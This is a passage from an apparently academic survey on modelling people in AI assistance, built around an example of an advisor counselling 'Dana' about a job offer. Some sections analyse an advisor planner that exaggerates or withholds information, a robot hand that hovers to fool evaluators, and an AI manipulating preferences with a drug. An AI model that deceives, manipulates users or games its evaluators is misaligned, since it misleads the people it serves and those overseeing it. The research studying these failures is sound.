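Suppose β₁ and β₂ are 1 and both actions have the same p(a). At her belief of 0.4, a career-minded Dana values Go at −2 and Stay at 0. Her first idea is Go with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.119. If the advisor recommends Go, she switches from Stay with the same probability, so she goes with probability 0.119 + 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.22. The recommendation brings Go to her attention but doesn't change her estimate of the firm. If she instead learned and accepted the advisor's belief of 0.8, Go would be worth 6 to her, and she would choose it unprompted more than 99% of the time. The rule therefore suits people who overlook good options better than people who lack a fact. De Peuter and Kaski note that their framework allows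 other kinds of advice, but they tested only recommendations.

The advisor plans by tree search, which simulates many futures from the present state. For each simulation, the planner draws one pair (θ, φ) from the advisor's current beliefs, simulates the interaction with that person, and scores it by that person's reward. The simulations that reach a particular response come disproportionately from people likely to respond that way, so the planner accounts for what the advisor would learn from the response. Advice therefore gains value when different kinds of people would respond to it very differently, because their response helps the advisor tell which kind of person it is advising.

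In the first experiment, simulated people planned day trips of up to 12 hours, choosing from 100 places to visit. About half had an anchoring bias that kept them from considering adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction onwards, the advised people had better trips than every comparison group, whether those groups had no help or had assistants that learned their preferences and then took over some or all of the planning. An assistant that could both advise and change the plan itself led from the eighth interaction. Modelling the bias also mattered, since advisors that assumed everyone had it, or that nobody did, fell behind after 11 interactions.

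In the second experiment, the simulated person managed an inventory of three products for 50 periods, and overestimated or underestimated demand. Simulated people earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with an advisor. An automatic system that knew their true reward function earned only slightly more, 187.6. The hybrid that had done best on the day trip earned 175.0 here, less than the advisor, so adding the power to act does not always improve results.

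These simulations favour the advisor in one respect, because it already had the two-step rule that the simulated people used to choose. The researchers tested errors in the advisor's model of the reward, but not in its version of this rule.

### Proposals that the person can override

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a system that proposes an action m, which the person either lets go ahead or overrides with an action of her own. Overriding has a cost c, which represents her wish to leave the task to the machine. This is delegation with a veto, so the system's action goes ahead if she does nothing, which would not happen if she were only receiving advice.

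The person and the machine each have their own model of the task, and they may disagree about how the world works or how much later rewards count. The machine uses a Bayesian best-response model, which adds the person's internal state to the state of the world and predicts her behaviour from it. In the notation used here, the transition function is the sum derived above, with a equal to m whenever she accepts. The hidden state also includes whatever the machine does not know about her, such as c or how she discounts the future, and the machine has a prior distribution over these unknowns.

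To predict an override, the machine also needs to know what the person expects it to do later. Çelikok and colleagues assume that she is optimistic and expects the machine to act exactly as she would from the next step onwards. Accepting the proposal is then worth Q(b, m) to her. Overriding it with her own best action is worth V(b) − c. She therefore overrides when

V(b) − Q(b, m) > c

Suppose a system will accept the job for Dana unless she intervenes, which reduces her utility by c = 3. At her belief of 0.4, she values Stay at 0 and Go at −2 if she is career-minded or −6.4 if she is home-minded. A career-minded Dana therefore lets the acceptance go through, though she still considers the job a mistake, and a home-minded Dana stops it. By the advisor's estimate, the first gains 6 and the second loses 3, for an average of 1.5. If the advisor had reported honestly and Dana had believed it,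 the average would have been 3.

In one simulation, a person would rather eat at a vegan restaurant than buy a doughnut, but gives in when the doughnut shop is close. She discounts rewards hyperbolically, by a factor 1/(1 + kt) for a delay t, so she can come to prefer a small reward nearby to a larger one further off. The machine drives without knowing k or c, and the shortest route passes the doughnut shop. With c = 0.01, she overrode the machine whenever they disagreed. With c at 0.4 or more, she let it take the shortest route however steeply she discounted. At values in between, the machine first tried the shortest route and she overrode it. It then learned to propose a detour two steps longer, which she accepted. The simulation counts this as help because it measures her welfare by the undiscounted total of her rewards.

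In another simulation, a person overestimated how often her movements would fail as she gathered food and repaired a shelter. The machine inferred her model within about ten of the 100 steps, and did better than both the person alone and a machine that ignored her beliefs. When Çelikok and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the person was right and the machine wrong, the machine learned from her overrides to do about as well as she did.

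The paper also identifies a problem that arises when neither side sees the state. In its example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones, and its sensor becomes less accurate with distance. The machine knows the sensor is good and would measure every rock from the starting point. The person thinks the sensor is poor, so a distant reading barely changes her mind, and she overrides the machine when it tries to collect the rock. The machine could repeat the measurement until she is convinced, but that may take longer than driving to every rock.

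Çelikok and colleagues derive a bound on how quickly the two sides' beliefs can converge. Let KL(μ ‖ b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the person's belief b matches the machine's belief μ and grows as they differ. If both have the right model of how the world changes and the machine also has the right model of the sensor, then on average over observations

E[KL(μ′ ‖ b′)] ≤ (1 − α) KL(μ ‖ b) + 3v√ε − (v KL(μ ‖ b) / (√2 log(1/λ)))²

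The mixing rate α measures how strongly random changes in the world erase old differences of opinion. The value v measures how informative the observations are, ε limits the error in the person's model of the sensor, and λ is a lower limit on the probability that either side assigns to any state. The last term reflects how shared evidence brings the beliefs together. The middle term accounts for the beliefs moving further apart, which may happen if the person misreads the evidence. The rocks never change, so α is zero and only measurements can bring the beliefs together.

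Dana's firm does not change while she talks to the advisor either. Suppose the advisor has several favourable documents, and a career-minded Dana thinks each is right only 55% of the time. Each document multiplies her odds by 0.55/0.45. Starting from a probability of 0.4, two documents leave her just below 0.5, and a third takes her to about 0.55. The advisor estimates that going is worth 6, so persuading her with three documents is not worthwhile if reading each one reduces her payoff by more than 2.

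### What the person thinks the advisor thinks

Optimism about the machine is a way to stop a regress. Without it, Dana may wonder why the advisor reports 0.8, the advisor may account for her suspicion, and she may account for that in turn. Each side's belief then contains a belief about the other's belief, without end.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), cut the regress off at a chosen depth. In their interactive POMDP, an agent's hidden state consists of the world and a model of the other agent, including the other's beliefs. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats the other's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. The solution starts at level 0 and works up, because the predicted actions at each level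 turn the next level into a POMDP. If each level has at most M possible models, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, a level-3 agent has to solve about a thousand. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to represent nested beliefs by using random samples of them, but this does not address the computation needed to search through policies.

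Stopping at level 0 limits what an agent can learn, as the tiger problem shows. If another agent may open a door, the tiger may move between two growls. An agent that treats those moves as noise learns less from the second growl, and it cannot learn over time what the other agent is like. Stopping at a higher level is safer, but an agent at any level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

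An advisor with a fixed human model is roughly at level 1. It models Dana and reduces her view of the advisor to the number w, which may change between conversations. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people do not reason through very many levels, which makes a shallow model more plausible. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents can change each other's beliefs only by giving them something to observe. This assumption suits advice well, but their update leaves the other agent's reward function unchanged, so it does not cover advice that changes what a person wants.

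### One planner for both players

A designer can also reduce the game to a POMDP without fixing the person's policy. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, is an assistance game in which a solution specifies what both the person and the AI should do. Because they share a reward, a single planner could instruct both before the game begins. The planner does not know θ, so it has to give the person a decision rule δ that maps each possible θ to an action. Dana's rule might be to ask about promotion if she is career-minded and about working hours if she is home-minded.

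In the resulting POMDP, the state is (x, θ), the observation is the person's action, and the planner's action consists of a decision rule for the person and an action for the machine. The best policy for this POMDP gives the best pair of policies for the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of types. If the person has ten possible actions, there are 100 rules for two types and 10²⁰ for 20 types, and the planner must combine each rule with every action of the machine.

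Malik and colleagues remove this factor by using the person's knowledge of the whole state. Each candidate plan for the machine specifies how it would respond to each of the person's actions, so the planner can calculate her best action for every θ and discard all the other rules. The same calculation works for people who choose imperfectly, provided that their choices depend on the values of their actions, as in the first step of De Peuter and Kaski's rule. In the solutions, the person sometimes takes an action that is worse in itself because the machine infers from it what she wants.

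Dana's consultation does not meet the condition. She knows her preferences but not whether the firm is sound, and the advisor has evidence she lacks. Both sides have private information, so the planner cannot work out her best action from the state alone. The method also assumes she knows the advisor's plan, but someone asking for advice for the first time does not know it.

### When the reduction fails

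The reduction needs a rule that predicts the person's response from the current state and message. It can still work for a person who learns if the advisor knows how she learns, because the modeller can add what she has learned to the state, as with w. Problems arise when the advisor does not know her learning rule, or when she is learning the advisor's policy while its developers are still changing it.

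*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which both sides learn. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives learning algorithms for both sides whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. The person's algorithm computes a good joint plan and changes it rarely so that the assistant can keep up, but real people may not follow this algorithm. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be settled before the game starts, and the paper proves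 fundamental limits for the case where preferences can respond to the interaction.

The reduction also fails if the person behaves strategically. Malik and colleagues explain that if she plans around the machine's future behaviour, her responses change whenever the machine's plan does, so one cannot write down a transition function before looking for the best plan. Dimitrakakis and colleagues find the same problem in a game where a person and an AI system have the same reward function but different beliefs about how the world works. The AI commits to a policy, and the person chooses her best response according to her own beliefs. Her action today depends on what the AI has committed to do tomorrow, so the current state alone does not determine her behaviour, and finding the AI's best commitment is NP-hard.

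The third way to fail is to have the wrong model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of an AI that wrongly assumes the person shares its correct view of the world. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2γd/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities that the AI and the person assign to the next states. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 180d, while the total reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.056. An AI that knows the person's actual beliefs can always do at least as well as one that assumes they match its own.

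An advisor can also do harm by correcting for a bias that the person does not have. Suppose it assumes that Dana moves only a fifth of the way from her belief to whatever it reports. An honest report of 0.8 would then move her from 0.4 to 0.48, and she would stay whatever her type. A report that the firm is certainly sound would move her to 0.52, which is enough for a career-minded Dana to go, and her average reward would be 3. A planner that maximises her reward will choose the exaggeration, since this POMDP has no separate reward for honesty. If she actually believes the report completely, a home-minded Dana goes too, and the average falls to 2.6.

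### Planning on a larger scale

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only with few possible goals, usually around ten. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the approach up to a version of the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed, and the best assistant it trained built about 7% of the house. It failed because it had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from one noisy reward signal.

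AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the house design and the player's next action from what has happened so far, and a separate tree search to choose the assistant's action based on these predictions. With the same simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

Its success with real people depended on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions with five players. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly, while those that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning. With an assistant trained against one of these, real players needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with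 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The result shows that planning under uncertainty about a person's goal can scale, but it does not test advice, because the assistant places blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested doing the same for language models, with chat messages as actions and a second language model playing the person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of simulated person matters. It explicitly treats the user as the transition function, with the user's intent hidden from the assistant. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model further trained on what real users had written to chatbots. Judge models that could see the intent scored the conversations, and the training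 was otherwise the same.

Then 283 people tried both assistants. The one trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, even though its scores with its training partner had risen. The one trained with the simulator based on real users won 58%. Using a larger simulator based on real users helped, but using a larger role-playing model did not. In a separate benchmark, the two assistants differed most on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. Career advice is probably closer to the open-ended tasks, since a good answer depends on what the person wants.

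*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulated user react to every reply with a first-person rating. The assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the conversation. All the assistants trained with simulators did better than the original assistant on a benchmark of user tasks, and those trained with the rating simulators did best. In Dana's game, such a rating would reward the advisor for how she feels about its reply, before anyone knows whether the firm is sound.

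## Inferring preferences and beliefs from what the person does

The human model H runs forwards, from Dana's state of mind to her actions. The advisor sees only the actions and has to work backwards. Inverse planning is the standard method. The designer chooses a model of how people turn preferences and beliefs into choices, and the advisor then uses Bayes' rule to find which preferences and beliefs would best explain the choices it has seen. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, give the rule in a general form, which in the notation used here becomes

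Pr(θ, b | a) ∝ Pr(a | θ, b) Pr(θ, b)

The first factor on the right comes from the human model. The second is the advisor's prior, its view of the person before she acted.

### What staying reveals

Suppose first that the advisor knows Dana's belief of 0.4 and is unsure only of her type. If she always picks the option she values more, both types stay with probability 1, so seeing her stay leaves the advisor's estimate at 0.5. The advisor can't tell whether she doesn't want the job or wants it but thinks the firm will fail.

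People are less consistent than that, and a softer rule lets the advisor learn a little. Let V be the value of Go minus the value of Stay, as Dana sees it. The logistic rule, by which De Peuter and Kaski's simulated people compared their own idea with the advice, is

Pr(Go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βV))

As before, β measures how reliably she takes the better option. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists and machine learning researchers arrived at the logistic rule separately. Economists assume that each option has some extra value that the person knows and the observer doesn't. If these values follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random to the observer and follow the rule exactly. In machine learning, the same formula describes an agent that gets a bonus for varying its choices.

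With β = 0.5, the rule gives these figures:

| What the advisor sees | Probability if career-minded | Probability if home-minded | New probability that she is career-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, at belief 0.4 | 0.731 | 0.961 | 0.43 |
| Goes, at belief 0.4 | 0.269 | 0.039 | 0.87 |
| Stays, at belief 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.599 | 0.07 |
| Goes, at belief 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.401 | 0.70 |

Seeing her stay before any advice raises the advisor's probability that she is home-minded from 0.5 to only 0.57. Seeing her go would be much more informative, but the advisor should give her going only about a 15% chance.

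### One choice, several explanations

In practice the advisor doesn't know b either. A career-minded Dana who thinks the firm is sound with probability 0.4 values Go at −2, and so does a home-minded Dana who thinks it is sound with probability 5/7. Both stay with probability 0.73, so an advisor could not tell them apart even after watching them make this choice a thousand times.

Rawat and Rust set out the general problem. Choice probabilities reveal only how much more a person values one option than another. For Dana, with r₁ and r₂ for the values of Go when the firm is sound and when it is shaky,

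ln(Pr(Go) / Pr(Stay)) = β[b r₁ + (1 − b) r₂]

The left-hand side is a single number, and the right-hand side has three unknowns even if β is known.

The two explanations may even imply opposite preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. This makes sense if she wants the money and believes, from the odds, that she will probably win. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes, from his confidence, that he probably will.

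Economists usually deal with the confound by fixing one of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as given, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and infers what the servers believe about where to aim. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, then infer their preferences. That assumption is a poor fit for a consultation. Dana is asking for advice because her 0.4 may be wrong.

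An advisor that picks the wrong explanation may not notice until something changes. Suppose Dana is career-minded with a belief of 0.4, but the advisor has concluded that she is home-minded with a belief of 0.714. The advisor still predicts her present behaviour perfectly. If she then accepts a report of 0.8, the advisor expects her to go with probability 0.40, but the true probability is 0.95.

### Advice as an experiment

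That failed prediction also suggests a remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer who knows how the world works can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person act in two environments that work differently enough. The advisor can't change the firm to create a second environment, but it can change what Dana believes about the firm.

The advisor learns much more from her choice once she has heard and believed an honest report of 0.8. Going then raises the probability that she is career-minded from 0.5 to 0.70, and staying lowers it to 0.07. One bit of information would settle her type completely, and her choice provides about 0.28 bits on average after the advice, up from 0.08 before it. It would provide about 0.32 bits if she believed 0.7 instead, so an advisor may be tempted to distort or withhold information in order to learn more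 about her.

How much the advisor learns from her choice depends on whether she believed the report. Suppose that, whatever her type, she accepts it fully with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps her belief at 0.4. If she then stays, the probability that she is career-minded falls only to 0.33, because she may have ignored the advisor. Her choice is also evidence about whether she believed the report. Staying lowers the probability that she did from 0.5 to 0.28, and going raises it to 0.81.

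*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a forum post, raises the worry that an advisor could rig what it learns about a person by causing the reactions it learns from. In the post's extreme example, an AI system gives someone heroin and takes the requests for more as proof that the person wanted it. A reply in the comments points out that an agent with a single consistent set of beliefs can't expect to gain in this way. In Dana's case, the advisor expects her to go with probability 0.677 and stay with probability 0.323. The average of its two possible new estimates, 0.677 × 0.704 + 0.323 × 0.073, is 0.5, the same as its starting estimate. Whatever message it sends, the advisor can't expect in advance to raise its estimate that she is career-minded.

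The protection disappears if one part of the system estimates her preferences and a better-informed part chooses the messages. Suppose flattery would make either type go, but the estimating part treats every acceptance as a normal response to a report of 0.8. It then assigns each flattered Dana a 0.70 probability of being career-minded. The post's author replies that a single agent with the wrong human model has a problem too. If its model counts any request as a sign of what the person wants, it will treat the drug as a legitimate way to satisfy her. The argument in the comments shows that the agent can't fool itself as judged by its own model, so it doesn't help if that model is wrong.

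### Why simplicity does not settle it

All these calculations assume that Dana follows the logistic rule. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner f, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = f(R). Their argument has five steps:

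1. The observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in every situation. Further observation, or further experiments with advice, can therefore add nothing.
2. Any reward function fits any policy. For every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question.
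4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.
5. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer than the absurd ones.

Suppose Dana stays before the report and goes after it. Three absurd explanations fit this behaviour. In the first, she has no preferences and just behaves this way. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so she never makes a mistake. In the third, she wants the opposite of what she does and gets every decision wrong. Each can be written as a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation must reproduce her behaviour when run as a program.

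Some of the steps are more secure than others. The second is a trivial proof. The third and fourth depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but they hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a reasonable explanation has to state the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Such an explanation also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures, and even within one person. The conclusion does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the right account of Dana were the shortest, its mirror image would be nearly as short, so a preference for simplicity would give the two almost equal weight.

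The practical consequences could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which can't be learned from observation alone. The forum post describes these assumptions as a bridging law between behaviour and preferences, and argues that choosing this law is nearly the whole problem, while the prior over preferences matters little. So the theorem doesn't rule out inverse planning, but the advisor's designer has to supply part of the answer and can't use data about the person to check whether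 that part is right.

### Building in the structure of mistakes

One response is to state which mistakes people make and estimate their size together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with language models as the subjects. Its choice rule has parameters for imprecise decisions, repetition of earlier choices, short-sighted planning and random lapses. A low contribution in its game could come from caring little about others, failing to plan ahead, or discounting future benefits. Joint estimation gives each explanation a probability, whereas a model without short-sightedness would attribute the whole effect to selfishness.

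*More Than Irrational* applies the approach to memory. A simulated user in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at the end of one of two arms. At each step, every memory of the object disappears with probability d. The user forms a belief from what it still remembers and acts almost optimally on it. At d = 0 it looks once and walks to the matching object, at d = 0.7 it turns back to check again, and at d = 1 it guesses without looking. Someone who saw only the movements might mistake the effects of forgetting for indecision at d = 0.7 and laziness at d = 1.

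The assistant must estimate d and the user's present belief together, using only the user's movements. It keeps a set of candidate values for d. For each one, it simulates many possible states of the user's memory, works out what a user with that memory would believe and do, and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the latest move. In simulations covering eleven values of d, the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01. Partway through one run, 0.4 and 0.6 both still looked plausible, because users with different memories often move in the same way.

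The assistant uses these estimates to choose between hints and direct instructions, which carry a larger penalty than hints. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to give its reminders just before the turn.

The inference works so well partly because the researchers tell the assistant what the user wants, how the maze works and what form the forgetting takes, and the simulated users forget in exactly that way. The assistant infers beliefs when the preferences are known, which is the reverse of Dana's problem. A real person may have both a poor memory and unusual wishes, and the experiments don't test whether the method could tell the two apart.

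### Asking the person

The advisor could also ask Dana. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because what she says is part of her behaviour, and an observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. That assumption is easier to accept than most. If she says that she puts her career first, and such statements are right 90% of the time, the advisor's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, whatever she thinks of the firm. If she also says that the firm will probably fail, that rules out the home-minded Dana with a belief of 0.714.

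The wording of the question matters, though. The answer to "Would you rather take the job?" mixes what she wants with what she expects. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs affect stated preferences in this way. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair, both legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, a second had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched nothing.

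The group that had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people per group remained from the 259 recruited, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The result is therefore decent evidence that beliefs can change stated preferences, but weak evidence of how large the change usually is.

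If beliefs affect what people say, an advisor that knows those beliefs can correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this is possible. In its motivating example, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators approved because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. A system that assumes they approved of what the hand actually did learns to hover, but one that knows what the evaluators believed can learn that they like grasping.

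In their model, a person cares about certain features of an outcome and rates what she sees by adding up the values of those features, each weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. The designer knows the ratings and the beliefs and wants the values. For Dana, the features are a job at a sound firm and a job at a shaky one, with values r₁ and r₂. If she is career-minded and can put a number on how good the job seems, her rating at a belief of 0.4 gives

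0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ = −2

Values of 10 and −10 fit this equation. So do −2 and −2, which would describe a Dana who mildly dislikes the job however the firm turns out. After she accepts the report of 0.8, a second rating gives

0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂ = 6

Only 10 and −10 fit both. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no such ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if the person's beliefs together span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. For Dana, two different beliefs about the firm are enough.

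The method is sensitive to errors about her beliefs. Suppose the report moved her belief only to 0.6, so her second rating is 2, but the advisor assumes she accepted the full 0.8. It then solves for values of 4 and −6, and underestimates how much she cares by about half.

Nobody can list exactly the features another person thinks in, so Lang and Forré don't require the advisor's belief model to match the person's exactly. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true model. For example, a model that distinguishes sound firms with long hours from sound firms with short hours could cover Dana's if she thinks only in terms of sound and shaky. A finer model also has more unknowns, so the advisor would need ratings at more beliefs to make it complete. Lang and Forré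 suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Language models as inference engines

An advisor built on a language model may never carry out these calculations explicitly. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want, and researchers have long used short stories to test language models for it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) argues that such tests can mislead, because the stories are probably in the training data, so a model may succeed by imitation. The paper instead uses a game in which the model has to act on what its teammates and opponents know or wrongly believe, and on what information it lacks itself.

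Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could infer goals quickly enough to be useful. An assistant watches someone work, guesses the goal and tries to help, and is scored on the time it saves. In a simple grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved no time when they had to respond without extended reasoning. Their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the assistant kept changing direction. In a simulated household, where the person might be setting a table or loading a dishwasher, the two models saved 9.4% and 17.7%. Both models belong to an earlier generation, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

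The researchers then trained small models using a form of inverse planning. The model proposes several possible goals with a probability for each, and earns a reward when those goals make the person's actions likely, so training doesn't require knowing the true goal. Training raised the saving in the household from 2.3% to 19.1% for a model with about four billion parameters. When the model could propose only one goal at a time, the saving fell to 10.3%. In a study with 12 real participants, the model saved 19.7%, against 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that was not statistically significant.

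Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises on a small scale during training, where a model can make almost any action look likely by proposing a goal that involves every object in the house. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by using a language model to judge whether each goal makes sense, so the goal of putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a very low prior. The language model's common sense serves as the normative assumption. It is probably more reliable for household goals than for careers, where sensible people want very different things.

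Beliefs are harder to test than goals, because researchers can rarely check what a person believed. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers beliefs from behaviour without any labels, and often matches or beats methods that use labels when predicting what people will do next. The standard benchmarks it reports are easier than a consultation, though, because they involve only one step and a few mutually exclusive beliefs. A model can also track what others believe and still make mistakes when applying what it knows about a user to the user's next request, so *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) evaluates assistants on both.

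### Helping without a full answer

An advisor often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The career-minded Dana with a belief of 0.4 and the home-minded Dana with a belief of 0.714 behave identically, and an honest report of 0.8 suits both. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions hold for every reward function that fits the data, so an observer can rely on them without knowing which function is true. They also describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Errors in the inferred preferences matter less in that task because the travellers who use the recommendations face much the same roads as those who supplied the data.

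Sometimes the advisor doesn't need to correct a mistake. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot that notices a person's false belief stays silent until the belief interferes with what the person is trying to do. A home-minded Dana's mistaken belief of 0.4 is harmless as long as she always chooses the option she values more.

Honest advice does require that the person use information in her own interest, so the ambiguity still matters, though less. At β = 0.5, a home-minded Dana who believes the report still goes with probability 0.40, although going is worth −0.8 to her. Her choices would be the same whether such departures from her apparent interest are mistakes or reflect good reasons that the advisor can't see, as the economists' derivation supposes. If they are mistakes, honest advice is worth 0.5 × 0.953 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.401 × 0.8, or about 2.7, hardly more than the 2.6 from deciding for her.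 If they reflect good reasons, it is worth about 3.6.

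## How advice changes beliefs, trust and choices

So far the advisor has aimed at Dana's good. An advisor with a different aim can also change her belief b, and economists have worked out how far when she knows that aim. In a variant of the example, Dana is career-minded, she and the advisor initially believe that the firm is sound with probability 0.4, and the advisor learns whether it is sound before sending its message. The firm pays the advisor a fee of 1 if she goes.

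### An advisor with a fee to earn

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the classic analysis of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk cannot persuade Dana to go. If she went whenever the advisor called the firm sound, the advisor would call every firm sound, and she would learn nothing from hearing it. More generally, the advisor sends whichever message makes her most likely to go, so in equilibrium every message it uses must lead to the same probability of Go. For that probability to be above zero, each of those messages would have to leave her belief that the firm is sound at 0.5 or higher. This is impossible because, under Bayes' rule, her beliefs after hearing the messages must average out to her starting belief of 0.4. Dana therefore stays even when the firm is sound and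 she would have gained 10 by going.

An advisor can convey some information when its interests partly agree with those of the person it advises. Suppose Dana has taken the job and asks what share of her savings to put into the firm's share scheme. The right share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The advisor knows it but would like her to invest 0.1 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share she invests and the share it prefers. The advisor can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would add 0.1 and she would expect it to. In the most informative equilibrium, it tells her only whether the right share is below or above 0.3, and she invests the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the advisor would like her to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.15 when the right share is below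 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so it reports truthfully. Crawford and Sobel proved that messages get coarser as interests diverge. In this example, the advisor can't tell Dana anything useful if it wants her to invest at least 0.25 more than the right share.

### Committing to a rule in advance

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the advisor can also bind itself to a signalling rule before it learns anything. The rule, which Dana knows, gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. An AI developer comes closer to making such a commitment than a human salesperson does, because the same software answers everybody and outsiders can test it.

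One possible rule is full disclosure, under which Dana goes with probability 0.4. The advisor earns more if it recommends Go whenever the firm is sound and also, with probability q, when the firm is shaky. Her belief after hearing "Go" is then

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

This equals 0.5, the lowest belief at which she will go, when q is 2/3. She then goes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.8. (If she stayed when indifferent, the advisor would set q slightly lower.)

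No rule can make Dana go with probability above 0.8. If she goes with probability G, and believes the firm is sound with probability at least 0.5 whenever she does, her average belief is at least 0.5G. That average must equal her starting belief of 0.4, so G is at most 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem by plotting the advisor's payoff against the person's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never passes below the plot. The curve's height at the starting belief is the highest expected payoff the advisor can get. Here the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve rises in a straight line to that point, and its height at 0.4 is 0.8.

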